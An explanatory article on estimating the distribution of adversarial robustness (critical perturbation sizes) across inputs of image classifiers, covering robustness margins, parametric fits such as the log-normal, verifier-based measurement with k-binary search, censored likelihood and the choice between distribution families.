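# Estimating how adversarial robustness is distributed, within and across neural networks, with parametric models

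## What is a robustness distribution, and why model it?

Adversarial robustness is a neural network's ability to keep its correct prediction when someone makes a small change to the input, chosen to do the most harm. Research on it goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that an imperceptible, non-random change to a test image could change a network's prediction arbitrarily, and introduced the term "adversarial examples" for the altered images. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) added that several kinds of model consistently misclassify such inputs with high confidence. A common illustration, also used in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), is a picture of a panda. The network labels the original correctly but gives a different label to a copy that people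 can't distinguish from it.

Whether a change counts as small depends on how one measures the distance between two images, that is, on a norm. The l∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The l2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean distance, and the l1 norm adds up the changes over all pixels. The choice can reverse a comparison. Take an image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 28 × 28 grey pixels, and let pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Brightening every pixel by 0.04 is a change of 0.04 in l∞ and of 1.12 in l2. Turning one black pixel white is a change of 1 in both. The uniform brightening is therefore the smaller change in l∞ and the larger one in l2, so a statement about robustness means little until one knows the norm. Most of the measurements on robustness distributions use l∞, partly because, as Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues, in *Robustness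 Margin*, point out, most verifiers support it. (A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no adversarial example exists within a given distance of an input.)

### The critical perturbation size of one input

A network f that classifies an input x₀ correctly is ε-robust at x₀, under a given norm, if it gives the correct label to every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε. It is then also robust at x₀ for every smaller ε, since the smaller neighbourhood lies inside the larger one. A single number can therefore describe the network's robustness at x₀, namely the perturbation size at which that robustness ends. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) call this number the critical ε value, or ε*, and define it as the largest perturbation size up to which the network provably keeps the correct class. "Critical perturbation size" means the same thing.

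In theory, ε* is also the size of the minimal adversarial perturbation, the smallest change that causes an error. In practice, a gap remains between the largest size that a verifier has proved safe and the smallest at which it has found an error. The idea predates the name. *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues, 2016) defined the "pointwise robustness" of a network at an input as the smallest ε at which ε-robustness fails. Other papers use the terms "adversarial radius" or "maximum perturbation bound".

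ε* is a worst-case quantity, because a single adversarial example within a given distance is enough to end robustness there, whereas the "probabilistic robustness" that Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, surveys is the share of random perturbations that leave the prediction unchanged. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) estimates the corresponding probability of failure, which can be tiny even where ε* is small, since random noise may almost never hit the one harmful direction.

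### From one input to a distribution

Some images sit close to the boundary between two classes and others far from it, so ε* differs from input to input. Draw an input at random from those that the network classifies correctly. Its ε* is then a random variable, and the robustness distribution is the distribution of that variable. Kielhöfer and colleagues describe it by its cumulative distribution function,

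F(ε) = P(ε* < ε),

the share of inputs whose critical perturbation size lies below ε. The randomness here comes from the draw of the input. For any given input and network, ε* is a fixed number, even if nobody knows it exactly.

Three of the usual measures of robustness can be read off F. Robust accuracy at ε is the share of inputs on which the network is ε-robust. Those are the inputs with ε* ≥ ε, so

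robust accuracy at ε = P(ε* ≥ ε) = 1 − F(ε).

Robust accuracy depends on which inputs it is computed over. Many papers use all test inputs and count as failures those the network already misclassifies, whereas F covers only correctly classified inputs. If a network classifies 98% of its inputs correctly and 90% of these withstand a perturbation of size ε, robust accuracy is 90% by the definition used here and 88.2% over all test inputs.

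The average minimal distortion is the mean of ε*. For a quantity that cannot be negative, the mean equals the area under 1 − F:

E(ε*) = ∫₀^∞ (1 − F(ε)) dε.

The mean is therefore robust accuracy added up over every possible threshold, so it does not depend on choosing one. However, the mean does not show whether a network has one group of very robust inputs and another that fails at the slightest change, because the first group can keep the mean high.

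Kielhöfer and colleagues propose a third summary, the robustness margin. It is the p-quantile of the robustness distribution, the perturbation size ε_p at which F(ε_p) = p, where p is the share of failures one chooses to tolerate. If p is 5%, for example, 95% of the inputs withstand a perturbation of size ε_p. Robust accuracy, by contrast, is the share of inputs that withstand a perturbation of a chosen size.

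Bastani and colleagues had already used F in 2016 under the name "adversarial frequency", the share of inputs with ε* at or below a threshold. This is the same as F(ε) except in how it counts inputs whose ε* equals the threshold. They paired it with "adversarial severity", the mean of ε* among the inputs that fail by that threshold. Severity distinguishes two networks that fail on equally many inputs when one fails only near the threshold and the other fails at almost no perturbation.

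### Why one threshold misleads

Most published comparisons of networks have used robustness at a chosen threshold. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) described point-wise measures for specific threat models as the most popular tool for such comparisons. Robustness at one threshold gives only one point of F, and the ranking of two networks can change with the threshold.

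Bosman and colleagues found such a case among twelve small MNIST networks that are widely used in verification research. At ε = 0.012, a common choice in other work, the network called "net" has a robust accuracy of 100% and the network called "relu_4_1024" has 93%. At ε = 0.04 the order is reversed: net has 49% and relu_4_1024 has 66%. In grey levels the two thresholds are about 3 and about 10 out of 255, so neither is an extreme choice. (The figures are for images from the training set; the same study found no significant difference between the distributions on training and test images.)

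Between the two thresholds, net loses 51 percentage points and relu_4_1024 loses 27. The critical sizes of net are close together, with no very weak inputs and many that fail soon after 0.012. Those of relu_4_1024 are more spread out, with some fragile inputs but also the highest median ε* of all twelve networks. So net is the better choice against tiny perturbations, and relu_4_1024 is better against perturbations of ten grey levels. Robust accuracy at 0.012 alone would not show that relu_4_1024 is better at the larger size. The ranking of relu_4_1024 and another network, net_256x6, also changes with perturbation size. relu_4_1024 is more robust at sizes below 0.06 and less robust at 0.08 and above.

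Robust accuracy at a fixed threshold is still the right number to report if the application supplies that threshold. Bastani and colleagues, for example, disregarded adversarial examples beyond a distance of 20 on the pixel scale of 0 to 255, because they cared only about changes too small to affect how a person classifies the image. Bosman and colleagues reply that the expert who must choose the threshold may not know enough to do so, and that robust accuracy does not show whether the inputs that pass do so narrowly or by a wide margin.

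Using the robustness margin does not avoid the difficulty. If two distribution functions cross, the ranking of the networks depends on the tolerated share of failures just as it depends on the chosen perturbation size. Kielhöfer and colleagues acknowledge that their ranking may change with this share. They also argue that the share is easier to set than a perturbation size, because engineers in many fields already work with acceptable quality thresholds, and this seems right. The remedy for the crossing is to keep the whole function. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) does this by proposing robustness curves, which separate the analysis from the choice of threshold and, as far as possible, of norm.

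### Standing in for the unknown distribution

Analysts do not observe F directly, so they estimate it from a sample of inputs with measured values of ε*. The simplest estimate of F(ε) is the share of sampled inputs whose ε* is below ε. This estimate assumes nothing about the shape of F. It is a step function that rises once for each distinct measured value and is zero below the smallest.

A parametric surrogate model takes the place of this staircase. The analyst assumes that F belongs to a family of distributions with a few adjustable numbers, the parameters, and chooses the parameters that suit the sample. The log-normal family has two. A variable is log-normal if its natural logarithm follows a normal distribution, with some mean μ and standard deviation σ. Then

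F(ε) = Φ((ln ε − μ) / σ),

where Φ is the distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and the p-quantile is exp(μ + σz_p), where z_p is the p-quantile of the standard normal. The family is a natural candidate because ε* cannot be negative and a log-normal variable never is. It also has some evidence behind it: Bosman and colleagues could not reject it for 11 of their 12 conventionally trained networks, though most of the networks that they had trained on adversarial examples did depart from it.

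For an invented network A, ln ε* is normal with mean −3.2 and standard deviation 0.5, and these two parameters determine every summary of the distribution. For example, moving one standard deviation up or down multiplies or divides ε* by about 1.65, so roughly two thirds of the inputs have critical sizes between 0.025 and 0.067.

| Quantity | Calculation | Network A |
|---|---|---|
| Median of ε* | exp(−3.2) | 0.041 |
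| Average minimal distortion | exp(−3.2 + 0.5²/2) | 0.046 |
| Robustness margin at 5% | exp(−3.2 − 1.645 × 0.5) | 0.018 |
| Robustness margin at 1% | exp(−3.2 − 2.326 × 0.5) | 0.013 |
| Robust accuracy at 0.012 | 1 − Φ((ln 0.012 + 3.2) / 0.5) | 99.3% |
| Robust accuracy at 0.04 | 1 − Φ((ln 0.04 + 3.2) / 0.5) | 51.5% |

The mean exceeds the median because the distribution has a long upper tail. The 5% margin is less than half the median, so a typical value overstates the robustness of the weakest inputs by more than a factor of two.

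The main practical benefit of such a model is that it requires fewer measurements. Measuring ε* is slow. With the search setting that used the fewest queries, Bosman and colleagues needed an average of 12,750 seconds of processor time per image, about three and a half hours, for networks that are tiny by current standards. At that rate, 100 images take about 350 hours. In experiments on three MNIST networks, Kielhöfer and colleagues needed about 100 measured images to reliably identify the network with the larger 5% margin when they assumed a log-normal distribution, and at least 200 when they assumed no distribution family. Both approaches also gave an interval around the estimate, which the analyst can use to judge whether more measurements are worth the computing time.

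A parametric model can also estimate quantiles that lie outside the sample's range. For network A, the 0.1% quantile is 0.0087. A sample of 100 inputs has a 90% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) of containing no input with robustness below that value, so the sample alone can hardly locate the quantile. The fitted model still gives an estimate, but relying on it is risky because it depends on the assumed shape of the distribution, and there are few or no observations in the lower tail to check it against.

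Assuming the wrong distribution for network A can give badly wrong margins. Suppose an analyst knows the exact mean (0.046) and standard deviation (0.025) of ε*, but assumes that ε* is normally distributed. The estimated 5% margin is then about 0.006, a third of the true value, and the estimated 1% margin is negative, which is impossible. Collecting more inputs would not help, since the analyst already has the correct mean and standard deviation. A plot would expose this mistake, but a wrong choice is harder to detect between families that agree well in the middle of the data and differ only in the lower tail.

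### Likelihood and two kinds of interval

To choose the parameters, we can score each pair (μ, σ) by its likelihood, which is the probability (or probability density, for a continuous quantity) that the model with those parameters assigns to the observed values. If the inputs are drawn independently, the likelihood is the product of the densities of the individual values.

Suppose the analyst compares network A's parameters with a rival pair that has the same σ but a median of 0.020 (μ = −3.9). An input measured at ε* = 0.02 is about 2.8 times as probable under the rival pair, while one measured at ε* = 0.06 is about 7.9 times as probable under A's parameters. Because the probabilities multiply, the two observations together are about 2.9 times as probable under A's parameters. The maximum likelihood estimate is the pair of parameters that makes the whole sample most probable. For an exactly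 measured log-normal sample, these parameters are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithms.

A different sample of images would give a different estimate, and an interval shows how far off the estimate may be. For example, an analyst who measures 100 inputs of network A might report a 95% interval of 0.015 to 0.021 for its 5% margin. The meaning of the 95% depends on how the analyst obtained the interval.

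If it is a confidence interval, the 95% describes the procedure used to compute it. If we repeatedly drew fresh samples of 100 inputs and computed an interval from each, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true margin. Because the margin is treated as a fixed number, the interval from 0.015 to 0.021 either contains it or does not, and the procedure gives no probability that it does.

A credible interval gives a range that contains the parameter with a stated probability. In Bayesian statistics, the analyst first chooses a prior, a probability distribution over the parameters that expresses what is plausible before seeing the data, and then multiplies it by the likelihood to obtain an updated distribution. A 95% credible interval contains 95% of the updated probability. The analyst can therefore say that, given the data, the model and the prior, there is a 95% probability that the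 margin lies between 0.015 and 0.021. Most people want to read a confidence interval this way too, but this reading requires a prior, and an analyst with a different prior may get a different interval.

With large samples and mild priors, confidence and credible intervals are often nearly equal. If both assume a log-normal distribution and that assumption is wrong, a 95% confidence interval may cover the true margin much less than 95% of the time, and the probability in a credible interval is conditional on an incorrect model.

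### Three levels of uncertainty

An estimate such as "the 5% margin is 0.018" can be wrong because of the measurements, the sample of inputs or the network, and a single interval seldom accounts for all three.

The measurement on one input is inexact even when the verifier works perfectly. Kielhöfer and colleagues used values found by testing perturbation sizes from 0.001 upwards in steps of 0.002, which only places ε* between two neighbouring sizes. The interval is wider when a query ends without an answer. In one experiment by Bosman and colleagues, about 9% of 107,495 queries ended this way: 3,432 ran out of time and 6,205 ran out of memory. An attack, which searches for an adversarial example without any proof, gives only an upper bound on ε*, and only when it succeeds.

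The sample of inputs matters even if every measurement is exact. The 93% figure for relu_4_1024 comes from at most 100 training images, the number Bosman and colleagues examined per network, so one image changes it by a percentage point or slightly more. On those images, 7% of the inputs fail by 0.012, so the 5% quantile of relu_4_1024 is below 0.012, while that of net is at least 0.012. Kielhöfer and colleagues started from 1,000 images and found the same two networks equally robust at the 5% quantile. Confidence and credible intervals usually describe this level of uncertainty, the one that shrinks as the analyst measures more inputs.

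The remaining source of variation is the network itself. F is specific to one set of trained weights, so it differs between architectures and between training runs of the same architecture with different random seeds. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) studies the differences between seeds. Differences between networks don't matter for a claim about one finished network. But to show that one architecture or training method yields more robust networks than another, the analyst has to train and measure several networks of each kind, because testing more images on one network gives no information about how the next training run would turn out.

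## How are the critical perturbation sizes measured?

Analysts estimate ε* by testing one perturbation size after another, because it can't be read directly from a network's weights. Each successful test narrows the interval in which ε* can lie.

### One query to a complete verifier

In each query, the verifier takes a network, an input and a perturbation size ε, and must determine whether any change to the input of at most ε alters the prediction. It is sound if it reports robustness only when no such change exists, and complete if it always reaches the correct answer given enough time and memory.

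*Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* (König, Bosman and colleagues, 2024) describes branch and bound, a method that many complete verifiers use. The verifier first computes a quick lower bound on the correct class's lead over the other classes throughout the neighbourhood of the input. If the bound is positive, no adversarial example exists there. A separate search looks for an adversarial example. If the bound is not positive and the search finds nothing, the verifier splits the problem into smaller ones, for instance by treating separately the cases in which one unit of the network is active or inactive, and tries again on each part.

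The number of parts can grow very fast. For networks of ReLU units, which leave positive values unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only moderately with network size. In practice, the analyst sets a time limit, and a query can end with a proof, an adversarial example, or without a result.

Queries close to ε* are the most likely to go unresolved. Far below ε*, the correct class has a large lead, so a rough bound is enough to prove robustness. Far above it, adversarial examples are usually easy to find. Near ε*, the smallest lead in the neighbourhood is close to zero, and only a very tight bound can establish whether it stays positive. Bosman and colleagues attribute the many unresolved queries on their harder networks to this transition zone, which any search for ε* has to enter.

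### From single queries to an interval

A network that is robust at one perturbation size is also robust at all smaller ones, so binary search can discard about half of the remaining sizes with each check. For their twelve conventionally trained MNIST networks, Bosman and colleagues searched a grid of 200 sizes from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002, which is about half a grey level. They set the upper limit high enough that every image would fail at some size on the grid.

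For an input with ε* = 0.020, the search starts in the middle of the interval, at 0.199, where the verifier finds an adversarial example. It finds more at 0.099, 0.049 and 0.023. The verifier then proves that none exists at 0.011, 0.017 and 0.019, which raises the lower end of the interval. The search ends with an adversarial example at 0.021, so eight queries place ε* between 0.019 and 0.021.

A query that reaches its time limit does not show whether to continue upwards or downwards, and the search stalls while waiting for it. Bosman and colleagues therefore used k-binary search, which they adapted from work by Cicalese, Gargano and Vaccaro on searches with delayed and missing answers. It runs k queries on the same input in parallel and divides the remaining range into k + 1 equal parts instead of two.

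With k = 2 on the same grid, the search would start with queries at about 0.133 and 0.267. If the verifier finds an adversarial example at 0.133, the program cancels the query at 0.267. Likewise, if the verifier proves robustness at 0.267, the program cancels the query at 0.133. If the first query to finish does not settle the other, the program lets the other keep running and starts a new query in the middle of the remaining range.

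Bosman and colleagues compared five values of k on 1,147 combinations of a network and a training image, with one processor core and a limit of one hour of processor time for each query. All five led to the same recorded values of ε*, but at different costs:

| k | Average queries per image | Most queries for one image | Average processor time (s) | Average elapsed time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
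| 1 | 12.68 | 74 | 10,162 | 9,781 |
| 2 | 11.78 | 19 | 12,750 | 6,717 |
| 4 | 18.33 | 31 | 19,582 | 5,574 |
| 8 | 28.51 | 54 | 27,234 | 4,433 |
| 16 | 22.46 | 54 | 15,657 | 5,878 |

The setting k = 2 was best by number of queries and was used for the MNIST distributions. It took about 31% less elapsed time than k = 1 but 25% more processor time. An analyst who is in a hurry and has many idle cores would choose k = 8, while one who pays for processor time would choose k = 1.

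The search strategy probably explains little of why k = 2 needed fewer queries than k = 1. Ordinary binary search on this grid needs at most eight queries if none fail, so the average of 12.68 at k = 1 suggests many failures. At k = 1, 5,643 of the 14,547 queries ran out of memory, compared with 131 of 13,516 at k = 2. This is odd, since a query running alone should have more memory available. Excluding failed and cancelled queries, k = 1 needed about 7.5 queries per image and k = 2 about 9.8.

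The theory behind k-binary search assumes at most one missing answer per search, in which case k = 2 should never need more than 11 queries. The observed average was above 11, and one image needed 19. Bosman and colleagues conclude that the assumption is unrealistic for neural network verification.

### Verification gaps

A search yields the largest perturbation size with a proof of robustness and the smallest with an adversarial example. The difference between them is the verification gap. If every relevant query returns an answer, the gap is one grid step. If the queries at 0.021, 0.023 and so on up to 0.039 all run out of time, the analyst knows only that ε* lies between 0.019 and 0.041. Bosman and colleagues use the term "critical termination" for a time-out or memory error that widens the gap in this way.

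When Bosman and colleagues used k = 2 on the twelve conventionally trained MNIST networks, critical terminations affected only 61 of 2,301 combinations of network and image (2.6%). The problem grew when they added two data sets, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of object) and GTSRB (German traffic signs), and retrained two of these architectures on adversarial examples. They generated the adversarial examples with either a single step along the network's gradient (FGSM) or many small steps (PGD).

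The CIFAR-10 and GTSRB measurements also used a different verifier, α,β-CROWN, which runs on GPUs, and a coarser grid with steps of one grey level (0.0039). The table gives the share of test images with a critical termination and, in brackets, the average verification gap among images with at least one answered query.

| Fully connected network | Conventional training | FGSM training | PGD training |
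|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, nn | 5% (0.002) | 31% (0.003) | 35% (0.003) |
| MNIST, relu_4_1024 | 19% (0.003) | 36% (0.003) | 31% (0.003) |
| CIFAR-10, 7_1024 | 44% (0.008) | 31% (0.017) | 30% (0.023) |
| GTSRB, 6_256 | 25% (0.005) | 66% (0.019) | 67% (0.005) |
| GTSRB, 7_1024 | 63% (0.010) | 76% (0.028) | 85% (0.029) |

On MNIST, many intervals became slightly wider. The PGD-trained GTSRB 6_256 shows the same pattern, with two thirds of its images affected and an average gap of just over one step. But for GTSRB 7_1024, the average gap after adversarial training is about seven grey levels.

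The CIFAR-10 row omits the images for which no query succeeded, which is why adversarial training appears to make verification easier. These made up 30% of the images after conventional training, 51% after FGSM training and 62% after PGD training. Together with the critical terminations, they bring the share of images for which the verifier failed to determine ε* to 74%, 83% and 91%, respectively.

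Convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, were even harder to verify. On two small MNIST architectures, critical terminations affected between 73% and 100% of the test images, depending on the training method. On two GTSRB architectures, they affected at least 85%, and the largest perturbation size with a proof of robustness was generally zero.

### What current verifiers can handle

These failure rates depend on the software and hardware that Bosman and colleagues had, including graphics cards with 11 GB of memory, and newer tools may do better. The field compares its tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, where each task consists of a network, a property to verify and a time limit. Eight teams competed on 25 sets of tasks in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Eleven teams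 submitted tools in 2026, and α,β-CROWN took first place. Neural network verification nonetheless "remains an open problem", according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

Verifiers now support more types of network than they used to. König and colleagues tested verifiers on 79 MNIST and CIFAR networks and found that most of the verifiers supported only ReLU networks. The developers of α,β-CROWN now list support for convolutional, pooling and recurrent layers, residual connections, transformers, and activation functions such as tanh and sigmoid. However, a verifier may still run out of time on a network whose layers it supports. State-of-the-art networks can have billions of parameters, and Bosman and colleagues wrote in 2025 that verifiers do not scale to them.

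Success in the competition is also weak evidence of how well a tool would measure ε*. The competition caps the combined time limits for one set of tasks at six hours, for example 100 tasks of 3.6 minutes each. Measuring ε* for 100 images could take up to 1,200 hours, with about twelve queries per image and a limit of one hour per query. A search for ε* also moves towards the perturbation sizes that are hardest to decide, whereas a competition task checks a given size.

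Using several verifiers can narrow the intervals. König and colleagues found that no single verifier was best on all tasks and that the leading verifiers often solved different tasks. If one sound verifier proves robustness at 0.025 and another finds an adversarial example at 0.031, ε* lies between these two sizes, even if neither verifier could establish both bounds.

Rounding also limits the accuracy of the measurements. A verifier may reason about exact real numbers, while the network runs in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds every intermediate result. An adversarial example very close to the decision boundary can therefore be valid in one implementation and invalid in another. Earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that violated the conditions by a small tolerance, so two contradictory answers could in principle both count as correct. Ladner and colleagues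 describe a stricter rule for 2026, which requires the altered input to stay within the permitted perturbation size with no tolerance. They acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on the software that runs the network. On a grid with steps of 0.002, rounding probably has a minor effect compared with the time-outs.

### Distances from attacks

If verifiers cannot handle a network, analysts can run an attack and record the distance at which it succeeds. This distance is an upper bound on ε*, but its error is unknown because a better attack might have succeeded closer to the input.

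The choice of attack strongly affects the measured perturbation size. In *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Siedel, Gupta and Morozov (2024) ran several attacks on CIFAR-10 networks. Many attack implementations are unsuitable for measuring critical perturbation sizes because they use the whole permitted perturbation instead of stopping when the label changes. Their proposed method moves the image in small steps of 0.0003 in l∞ and stops at the first change of label. With larger steps, the measured distances clustered at a few values and were too high.

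In a test on 20 images, three other attacks (DeepFool, NewtonFool and ElasticNet) gave l∞ distances that varied widely and were often much larger than those from the stepwise method. A fourth, HopSkipJump, did worse than the stepwise method on average but found closer adversarial examples for some images. Siedel and colleagues therefore run both attacks on every image and keep the smaller distance. This tightens the upper bound on the critical perturbation size, but the remaining error is unknown.

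The error may also differ between networks. Siedel and colleagues point out that an attack may work less well on a network trained against that attack. Such a network would seem more robust than it is, and comparing it with a conventionally trained one would exaggerate the benefit of adversarial training.

Failed attacks give even less information. On an adversarially trained network, both attacks failed on 4% of the images, and Siedel and colleagues assigned these images the largest distance found for any other image. This is a reasonable way to complete a plot, but the assigned distance is neither a measurement nor a bound. A lower bound requires a verifier, because statistical estimates such as CLEVER, which a later section covers, come without a guarantee.

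### The likelihood of a censored value

Statisticians call a value censored if they know only a range that contains it. Every measurement of ε* on a grid is censored in this sense, and time-outs make the range wider. Standard statistics has a simple way to fit a distribution to such data. Instead of the density at an exact value, each input contributes to the likelihood the probability of the range in which its ε* lies. For an ε* between a and b this is

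F(b) − F(a),

and for one known only to exceed a it is

1 − F(a).

The analyst multiplies these contributions and maximises the product as before. The maximum likelihood estimate usually has no closed formula, but a computer finds it easily.

For the invented network A, whose ε* is log-normal with μ = −3.2 and σ = 0.5, the contributions are as follows:

| Outcome of the search | Contribution | Value for network A |
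|---|---|---|
| Proof at 0.019, adversarial example at 0.021 | F(0.021) − F(0.019) | 0.03 |
| Proof at 0.019, adversarial example at 0.041, time-outs between | F(0.041) − F(0.019) | 0.44 |
| Proof at 0.019, no adversarial example at any size | 1 − F(0.019) | 0.94 |
| Adversarial example at 0.041, no proof at any size | F(0.041) | 0.50 |
| No answer to any query | 1 | 1 |

The strength of the evidence depends on how much the probability changes with the parameters, not on how high it is. Under the rival parameters from the previous section, which have a median of 0.020 instead of 0.041, the narrow interval from 0.019 to 0.021 has a probability of 0.08, so it favours the rival about as strongly as an exact value of 0.02 does. The wide interval from 0.019 to 0.041 has a probability of 0.47 under the rival and 0.44 under network A's parameters, so it hardly favours either. An input without any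 answer contributes a factor of 1 whatever the parameters are, so it provides no information.

The table also shows why attacks alone can't determine the distribution. If every input has only an upper bound u, the likelihood is a product of terms F(u). The product is largest when the fitted distribution places all inputs near zero robustness, which makes every F(u) close to 1. To get a sensible fit, the analyst has to add proofs or assume that the attacks come close to the true distances.

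Bosman and colleagues do not use this likelihood to build their distributions. Instead, they record the lower end of each interval as ε* and call it a conservative lower bound. This is defensible for a statement about the safety of one network, because the true distribution can only be more favourable, but it biases the estimate downwards. The grid alone lowers the estimate by about half a step, or 0.001, on average, which is about 2% of network A's median of 0.041 and about 6% of its 5% margin of 0.018.

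The error becomes serious with time-outs. If the analyst records the wide interval from 0.019 to 0.041 as an exact value of 0.019, this single input favours the rival parameters by a factor of 3.2, although the real evidence is almost neutral. Many such inputs would make the fitted median much lower.

The bias is largest for networks that are hard to verify, and adversarially trained networks tend to be among them. For GTSRB 7_1024, the average gap is 0.010 after conventional training and 0.029 after PGD training. If the true values lie in the middle of the gaps on average, the recorded values are too low by 0.005 and 0.0145 respectively, so the comparison understates the benefit of PGD training by almost 0.01, or more than two grey levels. Bosman and colleagues suspect that wide gaps partly explain why adversarial training brought little visible improvement for most of their convolutional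 networks.

### When time-outs depend on the unseen value

The formula F(b) − F(a) rests on an assumption that verification may well violate. Let f be the density of ε*, and let r(e) be the probability that the search reports the interval from a to b when the true value is e. The probability of seeing this report is

∫ₐᵇ f(e) r(e) de.

If r(e) is the same for all e between a and b, it is a constant factor that does not affect the choice of parameters, which leaves F(b) − F(a). The time-outs then provide no information beyond the interval itself. If r(e) varies between a and b, this formula is wrong.

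Suppose that in network A every input with ε* between 0.030 and 0.041 causes time-outs and is given the interval from 0.019 to 0.041, while the verifier measures every input with a smaller ε* precisely. An input with this interval must then have an ε* between 0.030 and 0.041, which has a probability of 0.23, not 0.44. The standard formula would also count values from 0.019 to 0.030, which could not have produced this interval, so the estimated robustness would be too low. If time-outs mostly affected the less robust inputs, the estimate would be too high.

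There are reasons to expect some dependence. Time-outs cluster around ε*, so the position of the unanswered queries gives some information about where ε* lies. More robust networks also seem to be harder to verify. FGSM and PGD training made the MNIST network nn more robust, and the number of its queries that timed out rose by factors of 69 and 59, respectively. To check whether the same holds across the inputs of a single network, an analyst can rerun a random sample of the unanswered queries with a much longer time limit or another verifier.

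An analyst can also avoid the assumption by computing two step functions, one from the lower ends of the intervals and one from the upper ends. Whatever caused the time-outs, the distribution function of the sampled inputs lies between the two curves, and so do its quantiles. Bosman and colleagues plot both curves, which differed significantly for all the fully connected CIFAR-10 and GTSRB networks except the FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 network.

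The same method is less reliable for a log-normal fit. Moving values down lowers the estimate of μ, but σ may rise or fall, depending on which inputs have the wide intervals. The 5% margin from a fit to the exact values may therefore fall outside the range between the margins from a fit to the lower ends and a fit to the upper ends.

### Inputs that drop out of the sample

Robustness distributions leave out the images that a network misclassifies, so the images included differ from network to network. Bosman and colleagues started with the same 100 MNIST test images for each network. They kept 99 for "net", which classifies 99.6% of the full test set correctly, but only 76 for "nn", whose accuracy is 75.7%.

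Excluding misclassified images makes a less accurate network look more robust if those images are mostly difficult ones that would otherwise have had a small ε*. The lower tail of its distribution then omits images that a more accurate network would classify correctly by a narrow margin. A network's robustness distribution could even improve if it misclassified its most fragile inputs.

Siedel and colleagues take the opposite approach and give misclassified images a distance of zero. If c is the share of correctly classified inputs, the distribution function over all inputs for sizes above zero is

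(1 − c) + c F(ε).

For nn, with c = 0.76 in the test sample, 24% of the images fail without any perturbation, so the 5% margin over all inputs is zero. For net, with c = 0.99, the 5% margin over all inputs is about the 4% quantile of F, so the convention makes little difference. A log-normal model can't include the zeros because log 0 is undefined, but the analyst can fit F to the correctly classified inputs and report c next to it.

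Unsolved inputs raise a similar problem. Dropping them means assuming that they are as robust overall as the solved ones. On the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, 62% of inputs were unsolved, so this assumption would determine the result. Bosman and colleagues left that network out of their further analysis. They chose not to replace the unsolved images with ones the verifier could solve, because that would have biased the sample towards easily verifiable images.

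## Which families fit the measurements?

The choice of parametric family matters because families that agree closely on typical inputs can disagree by a factor of a hundred or more on the most fragile ones. Most published evidence on ε* concerns only the log-normal family and comes from small networks.

### Five candidate families

To make the families in the table comparable, the two parameters of each are set to match the quartiles of the invented network A, with 25% of inputs below 0.029 and 75% below 0.057. The last two columns show what each family implies about fragile inputs.

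| Family | F(ε) | Parameters | Share below 0.010 | Share below 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Φ((ε − m) / s) | m = 0.043, s = 0.021 | 5.6% | 3.3% |
| Weibull | 1 − exp(−(ε/λ)^k) | λ = 0.050, k = 2.33 | 2.4% | 0.47% |
| Log-logistic | 1 / (1 + (ε/α)^(−β)) | α = 0.041, β = 3.26 | 1.0% | 0.11% |
| Gamma | (1/Γ(a)) ∫₀^(ε/θ) t^(a−1) e^(−t) dt | θ = 0.0105, a = 4.3 | 1.0% | 0.08% |
| Log-normal | Φ((ln ε − μ) / σ) | μ = −3.2, σ = 0.5 | 0.25% | 0.001% |

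(Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions.) The Weibull curve predicts that about 47 of 10,000 inputs have a critical size below 0.005. Under the log-normal curve, there would most likely be none.

The normal distribution is symmetric and extends below zero, so here it gives 1.9% of the inputs a negative critical size. It can still describe the middle of the data well if the spread is small compared with the mean.

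The Weibull, log-logistic and gamma families all have power-law lower tails. For very small ε, halving ε divides the share of inputs below it by a constant factor: 2^k for the Weibull, 2^β for the log-logistic and 2^a for the gamma. For a Weibull with k = 2.33, the factor is about 5. Under all three families, very fragile inputs are rare, but the share below any positive ε is never zero.

The log-normal has no such constant. Going from 0.010 to 0.005 divides the share by about 180, and the next halving divides it by more than 1,000. Choosing a log-normal therefore means assuming that fragile inputs practically disappear some way below the median.

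The families also differ in skewness. Log-normal, log-logistic and gamma distributions always have their longer tail on the right. A Weibull distribution can skew either way, which matters for adversarially trained networks. Its longer tail is on the right when k is small, it is nearly symmetric at k ≈ 3.6, and above that its longer tail is on the left.

### Normal or log-normal?

The claim that ε* is normally distributed comes from work on detecting suspicious inputs while a network is in use. In *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020) found that correctly classified images had much larger critical sizes than misclassified or attacked ones, so a program could reject any image whose critical size is too small. They also observed that the critical sizes of the correctly classified images followed a normal distribution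 on most of their networks. Bosman and colleagues say that their log-normal result contradicts this claim, and they cite the 2023 conference version, which has almost the same title, *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Local Robustness Verification*.

The two groups measured different quantities. Liu and colleagues ran a complete verifier on only one network, a fully connected MNIST classifier with three hidden layers of 30 units. For their convolutional networks they used an incomplete verifier, which may fail to prove robustness even where it holds, so the search yields only a lower bound on ε*. On the small network, the non-zero bounds were between 44% and 100% of the exact values. On a convolutional MNIST network, all bounds were at most 0.04, and several days of computation produced no exact values for comparison. Since the gap between the bound and ε* varies from image to image,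 ε* need not be normally distributed even if the bounds are.

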